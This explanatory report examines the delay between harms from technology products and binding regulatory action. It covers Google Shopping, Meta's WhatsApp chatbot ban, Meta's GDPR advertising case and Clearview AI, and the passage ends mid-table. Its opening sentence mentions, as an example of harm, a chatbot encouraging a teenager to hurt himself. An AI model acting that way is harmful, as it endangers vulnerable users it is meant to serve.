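# The delay between a technology harm and binding regulatory action

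## What counts as the delay and how it is measured

When a digital product harms people, a regulator or a court can order the company behind it to stop, for example when a search engine buries its competitors' results or a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself. Binding action usually comes months or years after the harm starts, and the harm often continues in the meantime. The delay is the time between the start of the harm and the point when someone with legal power forces it to stop.

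The delay is hard to measure because a case has several possible start and end dates. A company may launch a feature years before anyone outside the company notices what it does. An authority may then announce an investigation, publish provisional charges and impose a fine, which the company may contest in court for years.

### The dates in a case

*Onset* is the date on which the harmful conduct or product feature began. *Exposure* is the date on which the harm became public, through the press, researchers or a published complaint. The two dates can be far apart even for events as conspicuous as car crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) studied 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on media reports, and found an average of 170 days between event and report. Unlike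 a crash, the harm from a ranking formula or a data-sharing setting builds gradually, and outsiders may take years to notice it.

Exposure also tends to come from outside the company. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from the same database and found that companies' own monitoring had caught 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or litigants exposed the other 456. Companies probably catch a larger share than this, since a problem they find and fix quietly rarely makes the news.

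*Opening* is the date on which an authority formally begins its investigation or proceedings, but the work starts earlier. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes its procedures for competition cases in *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework* (2026). Officials first send requests for information or inspect a company's premises. They open proceedings only if an initial assessment shows that the case merits further investigation and priority. In cartel cases, the opening normally coincides with the provisional charges, so counting from the opening would leave out the investigation that led to them.

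*Preliminary findings* are those provisional charges, which EU competition lawyers call a statement of objections. They are not binding, so they give the company no new legal duty to change anything, though they are easy to mistake for a verdict. The European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021) explains that the company can then read the non-confidential part of the file, reply in writing and ask for an oral hearing, and that the Commission sometimes drops some of its objections or closes the case.

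An *interim order* is a binding order that an authority makes before deciding the case, to stop or limit the harm. It can come before or after the preliminary findings, and each law has its own test for when an authority may use one. An *infringement decision* is the authority's binding conclusion that the company broke the law, usually with a fine or an order. Some cases end instead in *commitments*, which are promises by the company that the authority makes legally binding, usually without finding a breach. The European Commission regards commitments as a quick way to restore competition because it does not have to prove an infringement. It can fine a company that breaks them.

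*Final judgment* is the court ruling after which no ordinary appeal remains. A company can challenge a Commission competition decision in the General Court and then, on questions of law only, in the Court of Justice. The *effective stop* is the date on which the harmful conduct ended or fell substantially, whatever the cause. This date matters most to the people affected, and it can come at any time after onset, even before an authority has opened a case.

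The measured delay depends heavily on the choice of dates. Suppose a messaging app begins passing its users' locations to advertisers in March 2016, and a newspaper reveals the practice two and a half years later.

| Date | Event | Time since onset | Time since exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2016 | Onset | – | – |
| 3 September 2018 | Exposure | 2 years 6 months | – |
| 24 September 2018 | Opening | 2 years 7 months | 3 weeks |
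| 15 October 2018 | Interim order | 2 years 7 months | 6 weeks |
| 22 October 2018 | Effective stop | 2 years 8 months | 7 weeks |
| 10 September 2019 | Preliminary findings | 3 years 6 months | 1 year |
| 3 September 2020 | Infringement decision | 4 years 6 months | 2 years |
| 1 March 2024 | Final judgment | 8 years | 5 years 6 months |

The delay is six weeks from exposure to the interim order, two years from exposure to the infringement decision, and eight years from onset to the final judgment, about seventy times the shortest figure. All three figures are correct, but none of them measures how long the app leaked locations, which was two years and eight months. Most of that time had passed before anyone outside the company knew, so even an authority that acted on the day of the newspaper story would have shortened the leak by only seven weeks.

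*Enforcement delay* is the time from onset or exposure to the first binding measure or the infringement decision. A figure for it means little unless both end points are stated. Counting from onset shows how long harm could build up. Counting from exposure is usually a fairer test of the authority, which cannot act on a harm it does not know about, although it may sometimes have received a confidential complaint before the public knew.

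### When no law fits yet

Enforcement delay can occur only when a law already covers the conduct. When no law does, legislators have to write one, and the time they take is *legislative delay*. The EU's AI Act is a long example. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and approval came in March 2024 (*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, 2024). Legislators then amended the Act in 2026, so the main rules on high-risk systems will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another (Liu, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, 2026). Authorities will not be able to enforce those rules until more than six and a half years after the proposal.

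*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that several federal AI measures took over a year to get from proposal to enactment. The slowest, which concerned a research fellowship in hydrology, took 664 days. Another of the paper's examples set up AI training for government purchasing staff. These times partly reflect the pace of Congress, but they are a poor guide to how long it would take to restrict a harmful product, because companies would presumably fight a restriction harder.

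The idea of legislative delay comes from the "pacing problem", scholars' name for the growing gap between rapid technological change and slower legal adaptation. David Collingridge described a related dilemma in 1980. A technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences, and hard to control by the time they are visible. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on the future of European AI policy, and most expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next decade.

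Liu's term "governance lag" is an attempt to turn the pacing problem into something measurable, in this case for robots and other machines that run on AI. Liu proposes to track three intervals in each sector:

- how long it takes before the deployment of the machines, and its effects on work, become reliably visible;
- how long institutions take to respond in substance once someone has verified a signal;
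- how long it takes for support to reach the affected workers or regions.

Liu counts a change in an enforceable obligation or the start of a formal regulatory or competition review as a response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. Counting the start of a review ends the delay much earlier than a measure of enforcement delay would, since a company under review may carry on exactly as before. Liu also wants each delay read together with a figure for coverage, because regulators can respond promptly to the deployments they see while most deployments go unreported. The proposal does not yet include any measured delays.

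### Four bodies of law

EU competition law forbids companies from making agreements that restrict competition (Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) and from abusing a dominant market position (Article 102). Dominance itself is legal. Abuse includes selling at a loss to drive out rivals, or refusing to supply them with an input they cannot do without. The European Commission and the national competition authorities share enforcement, and the Commission puts the maximum fine at 10% of a company's overall annual turnover.

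The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to collect or use personal data without a legal ground such as consent. It also imposes duties such as reporting a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours. National data protection authorities enforce it. In cross-border cases, the *lead authority* is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment, which for many American technology companies is Ireland. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover, as Mumtaz and colleagues note, or €20 million if that is more.

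The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content that users report, and requires the largest platforms also to assess and reduce the risks their services create. National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement, and the Commission takes the lead on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online*, 2025). According to the law professor Steve Peers (2026), the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and a platform can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments. The Commission can add a penalty of up to 5% of a platform's average daily turnover for each day it is late in complying with a decision (European Commission, *El marco de aplicación en virtud de la Ley de Servicios Digitales*).

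US consumer protection law rests mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and state attorneys general bring cases under similar state laws. Penalties have no cap tied to turnover. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone, but it can seek a little over $50,000 for each violation of an earlier order or of certain rules. For a product with millions of users, the total can reach billions of dollars. Many FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without an admission of wrongdoing. Consent orders are the nearest American counterpart to EU commitments.

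### Where the measurement goes wrong

Onset is often disputed, and in competition law it affects the size of the fine. The European Commission sets a fine by taking up to 30% of the company's annual sales of the product concerned and multiplying that by the number of years and months the infringement lasted. A later start date therefore reduces the fine, unless the fine has already reached the cap.

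The law may also have started to apply after the conduct began. The DSA has covered the first group of very large platforms only since August 2023. If one of them had launched a harmful feature in August 2021 and been fined for it in August 2025, the delay from onset would be four years. The enforcers would not be responsible for the first two years, which would be legislative delay.

An *open case*, one with no infringement decision yet, has no end date. If an authority opened a case in June 2024 and has not decided it by December 2026, the delay from opening is more than two and a half years, but its final length is unknown. Leaving out open cases makes authorities look faster than they are, because slow cases are the most likely to still be open. Statisticians have standard methods for this problem, which also arises in medical research when patients outlive a study.

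Any list of decisions also omits the cases that never led to action, including some that were well advanced. Heim (2021), in *The Curious Case of the European Commission's Missing Antitrust Jurisprudence*, found that of the Article 102 investigations the Commission had formally prioritised over about twenty years, it closed 20% without any finding, a few of them after issuing a statement of objections.

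Many more harms never reach an authority, though it is hard to say how many. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the responses reported in 6,893 entries from three databases of AI incidents. Between 33.5% and 44.6% of the entries, depending on the database, mentioned action by a court or regulator. That category includes lawsuits and investigations that have produced nothing binding, and the press over-reports legal drama. On the other hand, each entry rests on one news article, so the classification would have missed anything that happened after the article came out. The percentages are rough, but they suggest that only a minority of harms end in a binding decision, and those harms are probably not typical. Decided cases can show how long action takes when it happens, but not how often it happens.

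Finally, a company may stop before anyone orders it to. Of the 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues examined, 57.5% involved some form of recall, suspension or removal of the system, typically after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. The coding relied on keywords and did not separate withdrawals ordered by an authority from those that followed bad publicity, so the share of voluntary stops is unknown. If a company withdraws a product within days of a newspaper story and is fined three years later, the enforcement delay is three years, but that figure greatly overstates how long the harm continued. Treating the withdrawal as the end point makes the opposite mistake, because it credits the authority with what the newspaper achieved.

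## Google Shopping and WhatsApp's chatbot rule under competition law

In June 2017, about nine and a half years after the onset of the harm, the European Commission ruled that Google had abused its dominance in search to promote its own price-comparison service. In June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp, less than eight months after Meta had announced a ban on them. Both cases rest on Article 102, but the order against Meta is interim, and the Commission has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law.

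### Google Shopping

A comparison shopping service searches many online shops for a product and lists their prices, and it depends heavily on search engines for visitors. Google ran its own service, eventually named Google Shopping. According to the Commission's 2017 decision, Google began in January 2008 to show its service's results in a box at or near the top of its German and British search pages. Rival services appeared only as ordinary links, which Google's ranking algorithms tended to push down. Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. On average, even the best-placed rival appeared on the fourth page of results. Google extended the practice to eleven more European countries between 2010 and 2013.

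Foundem, a small British comparison site, complained to the Commission in November 2009, and other companies followed. The Commission took a year to assess the complaints and opened proceedings on 30 November 2010. After investigating for more than two years, it sent Google a preliminary assessment in March 2013, which set out provisional concerns and invited the company to offer commitments. Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, had said publicly in May 2012 that he preferred a settlement to a fine.

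Google made the first of three offers in April 2013, proposing to label its own results and show links to three rivals near them. Rivals replied that few users would click on those links. Google improved the offer in October 2013 and again in early 2014, when it agreed to display the three rivals in a format comparable to its own, with shopping services bidding for the places. Almunia announced in February 2014 that this met his concerns. The complainants sent detailed objections over the summer, and in September he said he could not accept the offer as it stood. The search results had not changed in the eighteen months since the preliminary assessment.

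Margrethe Vestager, who succeeded Almunia that November, gave up on a settlement. On 15 April 2015 the Commission sent Google preliminary findings that were now limited to comparison shopping. Google replied that the Commission had ignored competition from Amazon and eBay, where shoppers also compare products. The Commission answered this point in a second set of preliminary findings in July 2016, which also contained new evidence. On 27 June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to end the conduct.

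| Period | Approximate length | What filled it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 – November 2009 | 1 year 10 months | The conduct ran without a complaint |
| November 2009 – November 2010 | 1 year | The Commission assessed the complaints |
| November 2010 – March 2013 | 2 years 3 months | Investigation |
| March 2013 – September 2014 | 1 year 6 months | Three offers of commitments |
| September 2014 – April 2015 | 7 months | Change of commissioner and of procedure |
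| April 2015 – June 2017 | 2 years 2 months | Preliminary findings, replies, further evidence |
| June 2017 – September 2024 | 7 years 2 months | Appeals in two courts |

The enforcement delay to the infringement decision was therefore about nine and a half years from onset, a little over seven and a half from Foundem's complaint, and just over six and a half from the opening of proceedings. Only the last figure measures the formal procedure, almost a third of which was spent on the attempted settlement and the change of course that followed.

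The Commission spent most of the remaining time on evidence. It had to establish that Google was dominant in each of thirteen countries, that Google's shopping box and its demotion of rival comparison services diverted visitors from those rivals, that the diversion could weaken competition, and that Google had no adequate justification. It analysed 5.2 terabytes of search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries. It also gathered traffic figures from the comparison services and experimental results on how position affects clicks.

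In the meantime, traffic from Google to certain rival sites fell suddenly after particular demotions, by 85% in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France. Some sites recovered part of the traffic, but none recovered all of it. Visits to Google's own service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany from the start of the conduct in each country. The sudden falls are for particular sites and do not measure the loss across the whole sector, and some services might have failed anyway as shoppers moved to Amazon. Foundem closed in 2016, a year before the decision in the case it had started. In November 2025 a Berlin court awarded two German comparison services, Idealo and Producto, about €572 million in damages from Google, in a ruling open to appeal.

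Google changed its results in September 2017, within the 90 days. Its shopping service now had to bid for places in the box on the same terms as its rivals. Many rivals complained for years that the auction left them little profit and did not amount to equal treatment, so September 2017 is the effective stop only if the new system worked. Google appealed, but the General Court upheld the fine in full on 10 November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 10 September 2024. The final judgment came sixteen years and eight months after onset, but the seven years of appeals did not prolong the original display, because Google had to comply in the meantime.

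### Was the theory new?

Google argued that the Commission should not have fined it, because no earlier case had treated a company's favouring of its own service in search results as an abuse. It added that the Commission had been ready to settle, and would have been unlikely to do so if the breach were obvious. The lack of precedent also helps explain the delay, since an authority needs time to work out a new rule and a company needs time to respond to it.

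The US Federal Trade Commission investigated Google's favouring of its own shopping service in search results for 19 months. It closed the matter in January 2013 without charges, finding that Google could plausibly defend the changes as improvements to its search page. The European Commission maintained that using dominance in one market to gain an advantage in a neighbouring one was a well-established kind of abuse. The General Court agreed that Google could have foreseen the breach, and held that Google's earlier talks with the Commission about commitments did not rule out a fine.

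A later case helps to separate the delay caused by a new legal idea from the time that ordinary procedure takes. In June 2021 the Commission opened proceedings over Google's advertising technology, suspecting that Google favoured its own exchange for buying and selling online advertisements. The General Court approved the principle behind the Shopping decision five months later, but the Commission did not adopt an infringement decision in the advertising case until September 2025, four years and two months after opening it. The two cases differ in many ways, so one comparison cannot settle the matter. It suggests, however, that novelty and the failed settlement together added perhaps two and a half years to the Shopping case, and that a full case against a large technology company takes about four years even when the legal idea is familiar.

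### The first modern interim order

The Commission acted much faster in a 2019 case against Broadcom, an American chipmaker. Broadcom sold the main chips for television set-top boxes and internet modems, and its contracts contained clauses that pushed six large customers to buy all or nearly all of these chips from it. The Commission opened proceedings on 26 June 2019 and on the same day sent preliminary findings as a step towards an interim order. On 16 October, 112 days later, it ordered Broadcom to stop applying the clauses. This was the first interim order under the current procedural rules, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. The case ended in October 2020, when the Commission accepted commitments from Broadcom.

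### WhatsApp closes to rival chatbots

Meta owns WhatsApp and offers its own chatbot, Meta AI. Other companies, such as airlines and shops, message their customers through the WhatsApp Business API, a software link between their systems and WhatsApp. Makers of AI assistants used the same link to let people chat with their products inside WhatsApp. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner now responsible for competition, named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke among the assistants available there in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

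On 15 October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to bar companies from using the service to offer an AI assistant as their main product. They could still use AI for supporting functions such as customer service, according to SCL's *European Commission opens antitrust investigation into Meta's new policy* (2025). The ban applied immediately to newcomers, while assistants already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026 to leave. Onset and exposure therefore fell on the same day. Foundem had to infer from its traffic what Google was doing. Meta's rivals could read the rule in a published contract three months before it had most of its effect.

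**Italy.** In July 2025, the Italian Competition Authority began examining Meta's decision that March to pre-install its chatbot in WhatsApp. It suspected that Meta was imposing the chatbot on users (Italian Competition Authority, 2025). Because this case was already open, officials could interview OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 20 October and Meta on 22 October, within a week of the new terms.

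The Italian Competition Authority (2025) extended its case to Meta's new terms on 25 November and opened a procedure for an interim order the same day. Meta asked for a hearing two days later and filed its written defence on 5 December. On 16 December, Meta, OpenAI and the Interaction Company of California, which makes Poke, appeared before the authority's board. The board adopted the order on 22 December, only 27 days after the interim procedure began and 68 days after Meta announced the rule.

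When it announced the procedure, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) had argued that consumers seldom change their habits, so a chatbot shut out now might not win its users back later. The decision also describes failed attempts at compromise. OpenAI had offered to contribute staff and money towards running the infrastructure, and Factoria Elcano, the Spanish maker of Luzia, had asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said that chatbots strained systems not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

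The order covered only effects in Italy, and Meta complied only there, by exempting phone numbers with the Italian prefix. Marvin von Hagen, a founder of the company behind Poke, told Reuters that Meta should have suspended the policy worldwide.

**Brazil.** The makers of the assistants Luzia and Zapia asked Brazil's competition authority, CADE, for an interim order in November 2025. CADE opened an inquiry on 12 January 2026 and suspended the terms. Meta confirmed on 15 January, the day of the general deadline, that it would exempt Brazil as well, as 9to5Mac reported.

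According to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), three small developers had complained to the European Commission: the Interaction Company, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival. The Commission opened proceedings on 4 December 2025 for the whole European Economic Area except Italy. It sent preliminary findings on 9 February 2026, 25 days after the ban began to apply to all rivals. In the Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), Ribera said that the Commission had to act swiftly because AI markets were developing rapidly.

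### Meta replaces the ban with a fee

Meta answered the preliminary findings on 2 March and readmitted rival assistants for a fee two days later. Because the policy had changed, the Commission had to assess the fee and give Meta a chance to respond before it could make an order. On 15 April, it took the provisional view that the fee kept rivals out as effectively as the ban, according to the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026). It also extended its case to Italy that day, by agreement with the Italian authority. An oral hearing followed on 5 May. Meta also offered a month of free access that May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

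On 9 June 2026 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the WhatsApp terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access for rival AI chatbots. Meta must keep those terms until the final decision (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) gave June 2029 as the latest end date. The order quickly affected at least one rival. On 11 June, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026) reported that Poke would return.

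| Authority | Interim order | Days since the announcement | Relation to the 15 January deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 22 December 2025 | 68 | 24 days before |
| Brazil | 12 January 2026 | 89 | 3 days before |
| European Commission | 9 June 2026 | 237 | 145 days after |

Italy and the Commission both applied Article 102 to the same contract, so the law on abuse cannot explain why the Commission took 169 days longer. Part of the gap arose because Italy already had a case open. The fee also contributed, since more than three months passed between Meta's change of policy and the order. Google's offers had delayed the Shopping case in a similar way, although Google was proposing a settlement, while Meta simply put its new policy into effect. A company can gain time by changing the conduct under investigation, even if it does not intend to.

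In Brazil, CADE's tribunal unanimously confirmed the suspension on 4 March, reasoning, as CADE reported, that the order merely kept things as they had been and did Meta no serious harm. With the order in force, Meta then began charging for messages that chatbots sent to Brazilian users. It argued that the order forbade it to exclude chatbots but not to charge them, and that the fee was commercially reasonable. The tribunal disagreed, and in April it upheld a fine of 250,000 reais (roughly €40,000) a day until Meta fully complied, CADE announced. Meta's turnover in 2024 averaged more than €400 million a day. The Commission can fine Meta up to 5% of average daily turnover for breaching its order, or about €21 million a day on the 2024 figures.

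### Meta's defence

Meta publicly objected that the Commission's order was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it, Chan reported. OpenAI took part in the Italian proceedings and would gain from the order, but the companies that complained to the Commission are much smaller, and free access was Meta's own policy until October 2025. Poke's makers told Ferrari and Crofts that they were open to "reasonable" charges and would prefer a price per user to one per message. Ribera said the actual fee was more than competitors could sustain, but Chan noted that she gave no details, so her claim is hard to check.

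Meta also maintained that its rivals did not need WhatsApp. A report carried by Euronext noted that the company had pointed to app stores, websites, devices and operating systems as other ways to reach users. Luzia's history lends support to both sides. It launched on WhatsApp and Telegram in April 2023, and messaging apps were evidently a useful way for a newcomer without a known brand to reach users, but it released its own app in January 2024.

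The Commission rejected this argument and the one about technical strain in the full text of its decision, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, state that the company appealed to the General Court in August 2026. The main investigation was still open at that point and had no legal deadline.

### The time that full proof takes

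The Commission bound Broadcom 112 days after opening proceedings, Meta after 187 days and Google after about 2,400 days. These figures do not isolate the effect of the procedure, because Google's conduct was much harder to examine. Meta's rule had a date and a text, and the Commission could order the company to restore its previous terms. Google kept changing its ranking system, and there was no earlier version of the search page that it could simply have restored. An interim order in 2011 would have had to specify how Google should treat its rivals, and later negotiations failed over that question.

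A fairer estimate of how long it took to prove the infringement in Google's case excludes the year before proceedings opened and the two years of attempted settlement and its aftermath. That leaves about four and a half years for the investigation and the exchanges over the preliminary findings. For an interim order, the Commission needed only to show that an infringement was likely at first sight and that waiting risked serious and irreparable harm.

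The Commission still has to decide the full case against Meta. The law firm Steptoe, in *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, expects the outcome to depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive, and on whether withdrawing it eliminates effective competition. To settle these questions, the Commission will need evidence on how people find and use chatbots, in a market that changes from month to month. The interim order can last until June 2029 at the latest, which gives the Commission about three and a half years from the opening of the case. The case may end earlier in commitments, as Broadcom's did.

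The interim order changes who is harmed by the delay. While Google negotiated, its shopping box stayed at the top of the page and its rivals lost visitors. Meta has to carry its rivals' chatbots free of charge for as long as the investigation lasts, so it has a reason to want a quick decision or a settlement. The Commission has less reason to hurry. If it finds no infringement, Meta will have given away for up to three years a service it was entitled to charge for. In 2001 the Commission made an interim order against the data company IMS Health, and the court suspended it within months because of a similar risk.

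## Meta's advertising and Clearview AI under the GDPR

Privacy authorities also have a slow procedure and a fast one, and they used both against Meta over the same advertising. The ordinary GDPR procedure took 55 months to produce a binding decision. Meta still did not ask its users for consent, so Norway used the fast procedure to impose a temporary ban, and an order for the whole European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) followed within four months.

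Within about a year of the first coordinated complaints, European regulators ordered Clearview AI, an American company that sells a search engine for faces, to stop. But it has no office or assets in the EU and has ignored the EU orders.

### The complaints against Meta

Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data without the person's consent if it has another legal ground. It may use data that it needs to perform a contract with the person, as a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. It may also claim a "legitimate interest" in using the data, as long as the person's interests do not outweigh it.

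Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Meta, then called Facebook, changed its legal basis for personalised advertising from consent to contract. It wrote the advertising into the terms of service of Facebook and Instagram, which users had to accept to keep using the service. noyb, a Viennese privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, called this forced consent. It filed complaints on behalf of an Austrian Facebook user and a Belgian Instagram user on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023) confirms the date. Since the law, the new terms and the complaints all date from about the same time, the delay is practically the same whether measured from the harm's onset or its exposure.

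### How the case crossed borders

The complaints came from Austria and Belgium, but Meta's lead authority, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), was responsible for deciding them. The DPC finished a draft decision on Facebook in October 2021, about 40 months after noyb had complained. The GDPR set no deadline for this stage, but a 2025 EU regulation is meant to add one.

A draft decision is not binding. The lead authority has to send it to the authorities of the other countries concerned, which have four weeks to raise "relevant and reasoned" objections. The Irish draft broadly accepted that Meta could rely on its contract with users. It proposed fines of up to €59 million because Meta had not told users clearly enough what it did with their data, according to The Irish Times' *Europe’s verdict on Ireland’s Data Protection Commission is damning*. Authorities from nine countries, including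 Germany, Italy, Spain and Norway, objected.

The lead authority can then revise its draft. If it rejects the objections, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, a body of the national authorities that can overrule any one of them by a two-thirds majority. The Irish Times reported that the Board had done this in only six of more than 500 cross-border cases. One regulator told the newspaper that the majority against Ireland had been considerably larger than two-thirds. In December 2022 the Board ruled that Meta's contract with its users did not justify personalised advertising.

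The Board's ruling bound only the DPC, which, as lead authority, had one month to turn it into a decision against Meta. The DPC's two decisions are dated 31 December 2022 (Data Protection Commission, *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, 2022), and it announced them on 4 January 2023 (Data Protection Commission, 2023). It fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, and gave the company three months to comply.

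The Board had also told the DPC to investigate Meta's use of personal data more widely. The DPC believed the Board had no power to direct its investigations and said it would go to court, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches* (2023). The EU's General Court rejected the DPC's case in January 2025.

The outcome changed during the roughly 14 months between the Irish draft and the Board's ruling. The draft would have let Meta continue personalised advertising after improving its explanations. The final decisions found the advertising itself unlawful and imposed fines more than six times the proposed maximum. Without the other authorities' involvement, Ireland would have finished the case sooner but left the main complaint unresolved.

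### Was Ireland too slow?

noyb blamed the DPC for most of the delay. In its factsheet, noyb's *IRELAND*, it objected to the many layers of a single procedure, which might include a draft report, a final report, a preliminary draft decision and a draft decision. The file could exceed 5,000 pages even on a simple legal question. By noyb's count, the Board had given clear guidance on the question in the Meta case after eight months. The group also calculated that the DPC had received 19,581 complaints under the GDPR and reached 37 formal decisions in five years, only eight of them based on a complaint.

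The DPC answered that it settled many complaints amicably, without a formal decision. noyb disputed this, saying the DPC closed some complaints without the complainant's agreement. Helen Dixon, the commissioner at the time, argued that large inquiries had to follow fair procedures because companies would challenge any shortcut in court. In its annual report for 2022, the DPC claimed credit for two-thirds of the fines issued in Europe that year. noyb replied that the Board had forced the DPC to impose the largest ones.

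Andrea Jelinek, who then chaired the Board, also defended the DPC, even though the Board had just overruled it. She told The Irish Times that Ireland had an unusual concentration of technology companies and that the new cross-border powers needed time to become established. She added that competition law had taken ten years to start working. Ulrich Kelber, the German federal commissioner, replied that some investigations had plainly taken too long. Several people interviewed by the newspaper blamed Irish data protection legislation, which requires many steps, as well as the officials who applied it.

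A French case supports the view that the procedure mattered. On the same day in May 2018, noyb complained to the French authority about Google's Android phones. Google's Irish office did not yet take the relevant decisions about users' data, so Google had no lead authority and France could act alone. The French authority fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019, after eight months. The legal question was somewhat easier than in the Meta case, because Google claimed to have its users' consent and France only had to decide whether that consent was valid, but this hardly explains why the Meta case took 47 months longer.

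### Norway acts alone

Meta's three months to comply ran out in early April 2023. It stopped relying on contract as its legal basis for personalised advertising and claimed a legitimate interest instead. Users could object by filling in a form, but those who did nothing still received personalised advertising. On 4 July, in a German competition case, the Court of Justice held that a legitimate interest could not justify this kind of advertising without the user's consent.

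Ten days later, on 14 July, Norway's data protection authority banned Meta from using Norwegians' data for behavioural advertising on the basis of either contract or legitimate interest, according to a Board statement reproduced in EFDPO's *EDPB publishes urgent binding decision regarding Meta*. The ban took effect on 4 August. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR, which allows any authority to bypass the lead authority in exceptional circumstances and impose measures on its own territory for up to three months.

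Meta kept the advertising running, and from mid-August Norway fined it 1 million crowns a day, about $90,000. Meta's worldwide revenue that year was around $135 billion, or roughly $90,000 every 20 seconds. Meta asked an Oslo court to suspend the ban and lost in September.

The ban protected only people in Norway and could not last beyond 3 November, so on 26 September the Norwegian authority asked the Board for an urgent binding decision covering the whole European Economic Area. The Board adopted it on 27 October and gave Ireland two weeks to impose a permanent ban, according to the EDPB's *86th Plenary meeting* (2023). Anu Talus, Jelinek's successor as chair, noted that the DPC itself had found that Meta had not shown compliance with the earlier orders, as Silicon UK's *Europe Expands Ban On Meta’s ‘Behavioural Ad’ Practices* reported. Ireland adopted the ban on 10 November. The Norwegian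 authority estimated that it affected about 250 million users, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook owner faces EU ban on targeted advertising, Norway says*.

| Period | Approximate length | What filled it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 – October 2021 | 40 months | Ireland investigated and wrote its draft |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 14 months | Objections and the Board's ruling |
| December 2022 | 1 month | Ireland adopted its decisions |
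| January – July 2023 | 6½ months | Time to comply, and Meta's switch to legitimate interest |
| July – October 2023 | 3½ months | Norway's ban and the Board's urgent decision |
| October – November 2023 | ½ month | Ireland adopted the permanent ban |

The ordinary procedure took 55 months from complaint to binding decision, while the urgent one took four months from Norway's ban to the permanent ban. Urgency alone explains only part of the difference, because by July 2023 the Board had rejected Meta's contract argument and the Court of Justice had rejected its other argument, so Norway did not have to establish that Meta's conduct was unlawful. A similar ban in 2018 would have rested on an untested reading of a new law. The urgent procedure did clearly shorten the period after the first decision, when Meta could have kept changing its legal basis while Ireland assessed each new one.

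On 1 August 2023, less than three weeks after Norway's ban, Meta announced that it intended to ask European users for consent. It attributed the change to several developments, including the recent court ruling and the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms that would soon apply to Meta. It is therefore uncertain how much Norway's ban contributed to the change.

In November 2023, Meta asked European users to either accept personalised advertising or pay for a version without ads. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone. noyb complained that consent is not freely given if refusing costs that much. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because this choice did not comply with the Digital Markets Act. November 2023, 65 months after the complaints, is therefore the effective stop for personalised advertising that Meta showed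 without asking users, but not for advertising that users accepted only to avoid the fee.

### A search engine for faces

Clearview's software searches the public internet for pictures of faces, copies them without asking the people in them for permission, and converts each face into a code that describes its features. When a customer uploads a photo of a stranger, the software returns other pictures of the same person with links to the pages they came from. The company mainly sells these searches to police forces and government agencies.

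Clearview operated in near secrecy until the *New York Times* described it in January 2020, when its database held more than three billion images. The harm probably began two or three years earlier, though the start is hard to date. The Australian and British authorities opened a joint investigation in July 2020. In February 2021, Canada's privacy commissioner told Clearview to stay out of the country but could not issue a binding order.

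On 27 May 2021, activist groups complained about Clearview AI in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom. The dates of most of the decisions that followed come from *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, a chronology by Privacy International, one of those groups.

| Date | Event | Months since exposure | Images claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Exposure | – | over 3 billion |
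| 14 October 2021 | Australia orders Clearview to stop collecting and to delete | 21 | over 10 billion |
| 16 December 2021 | France orders the same | 23 | – |
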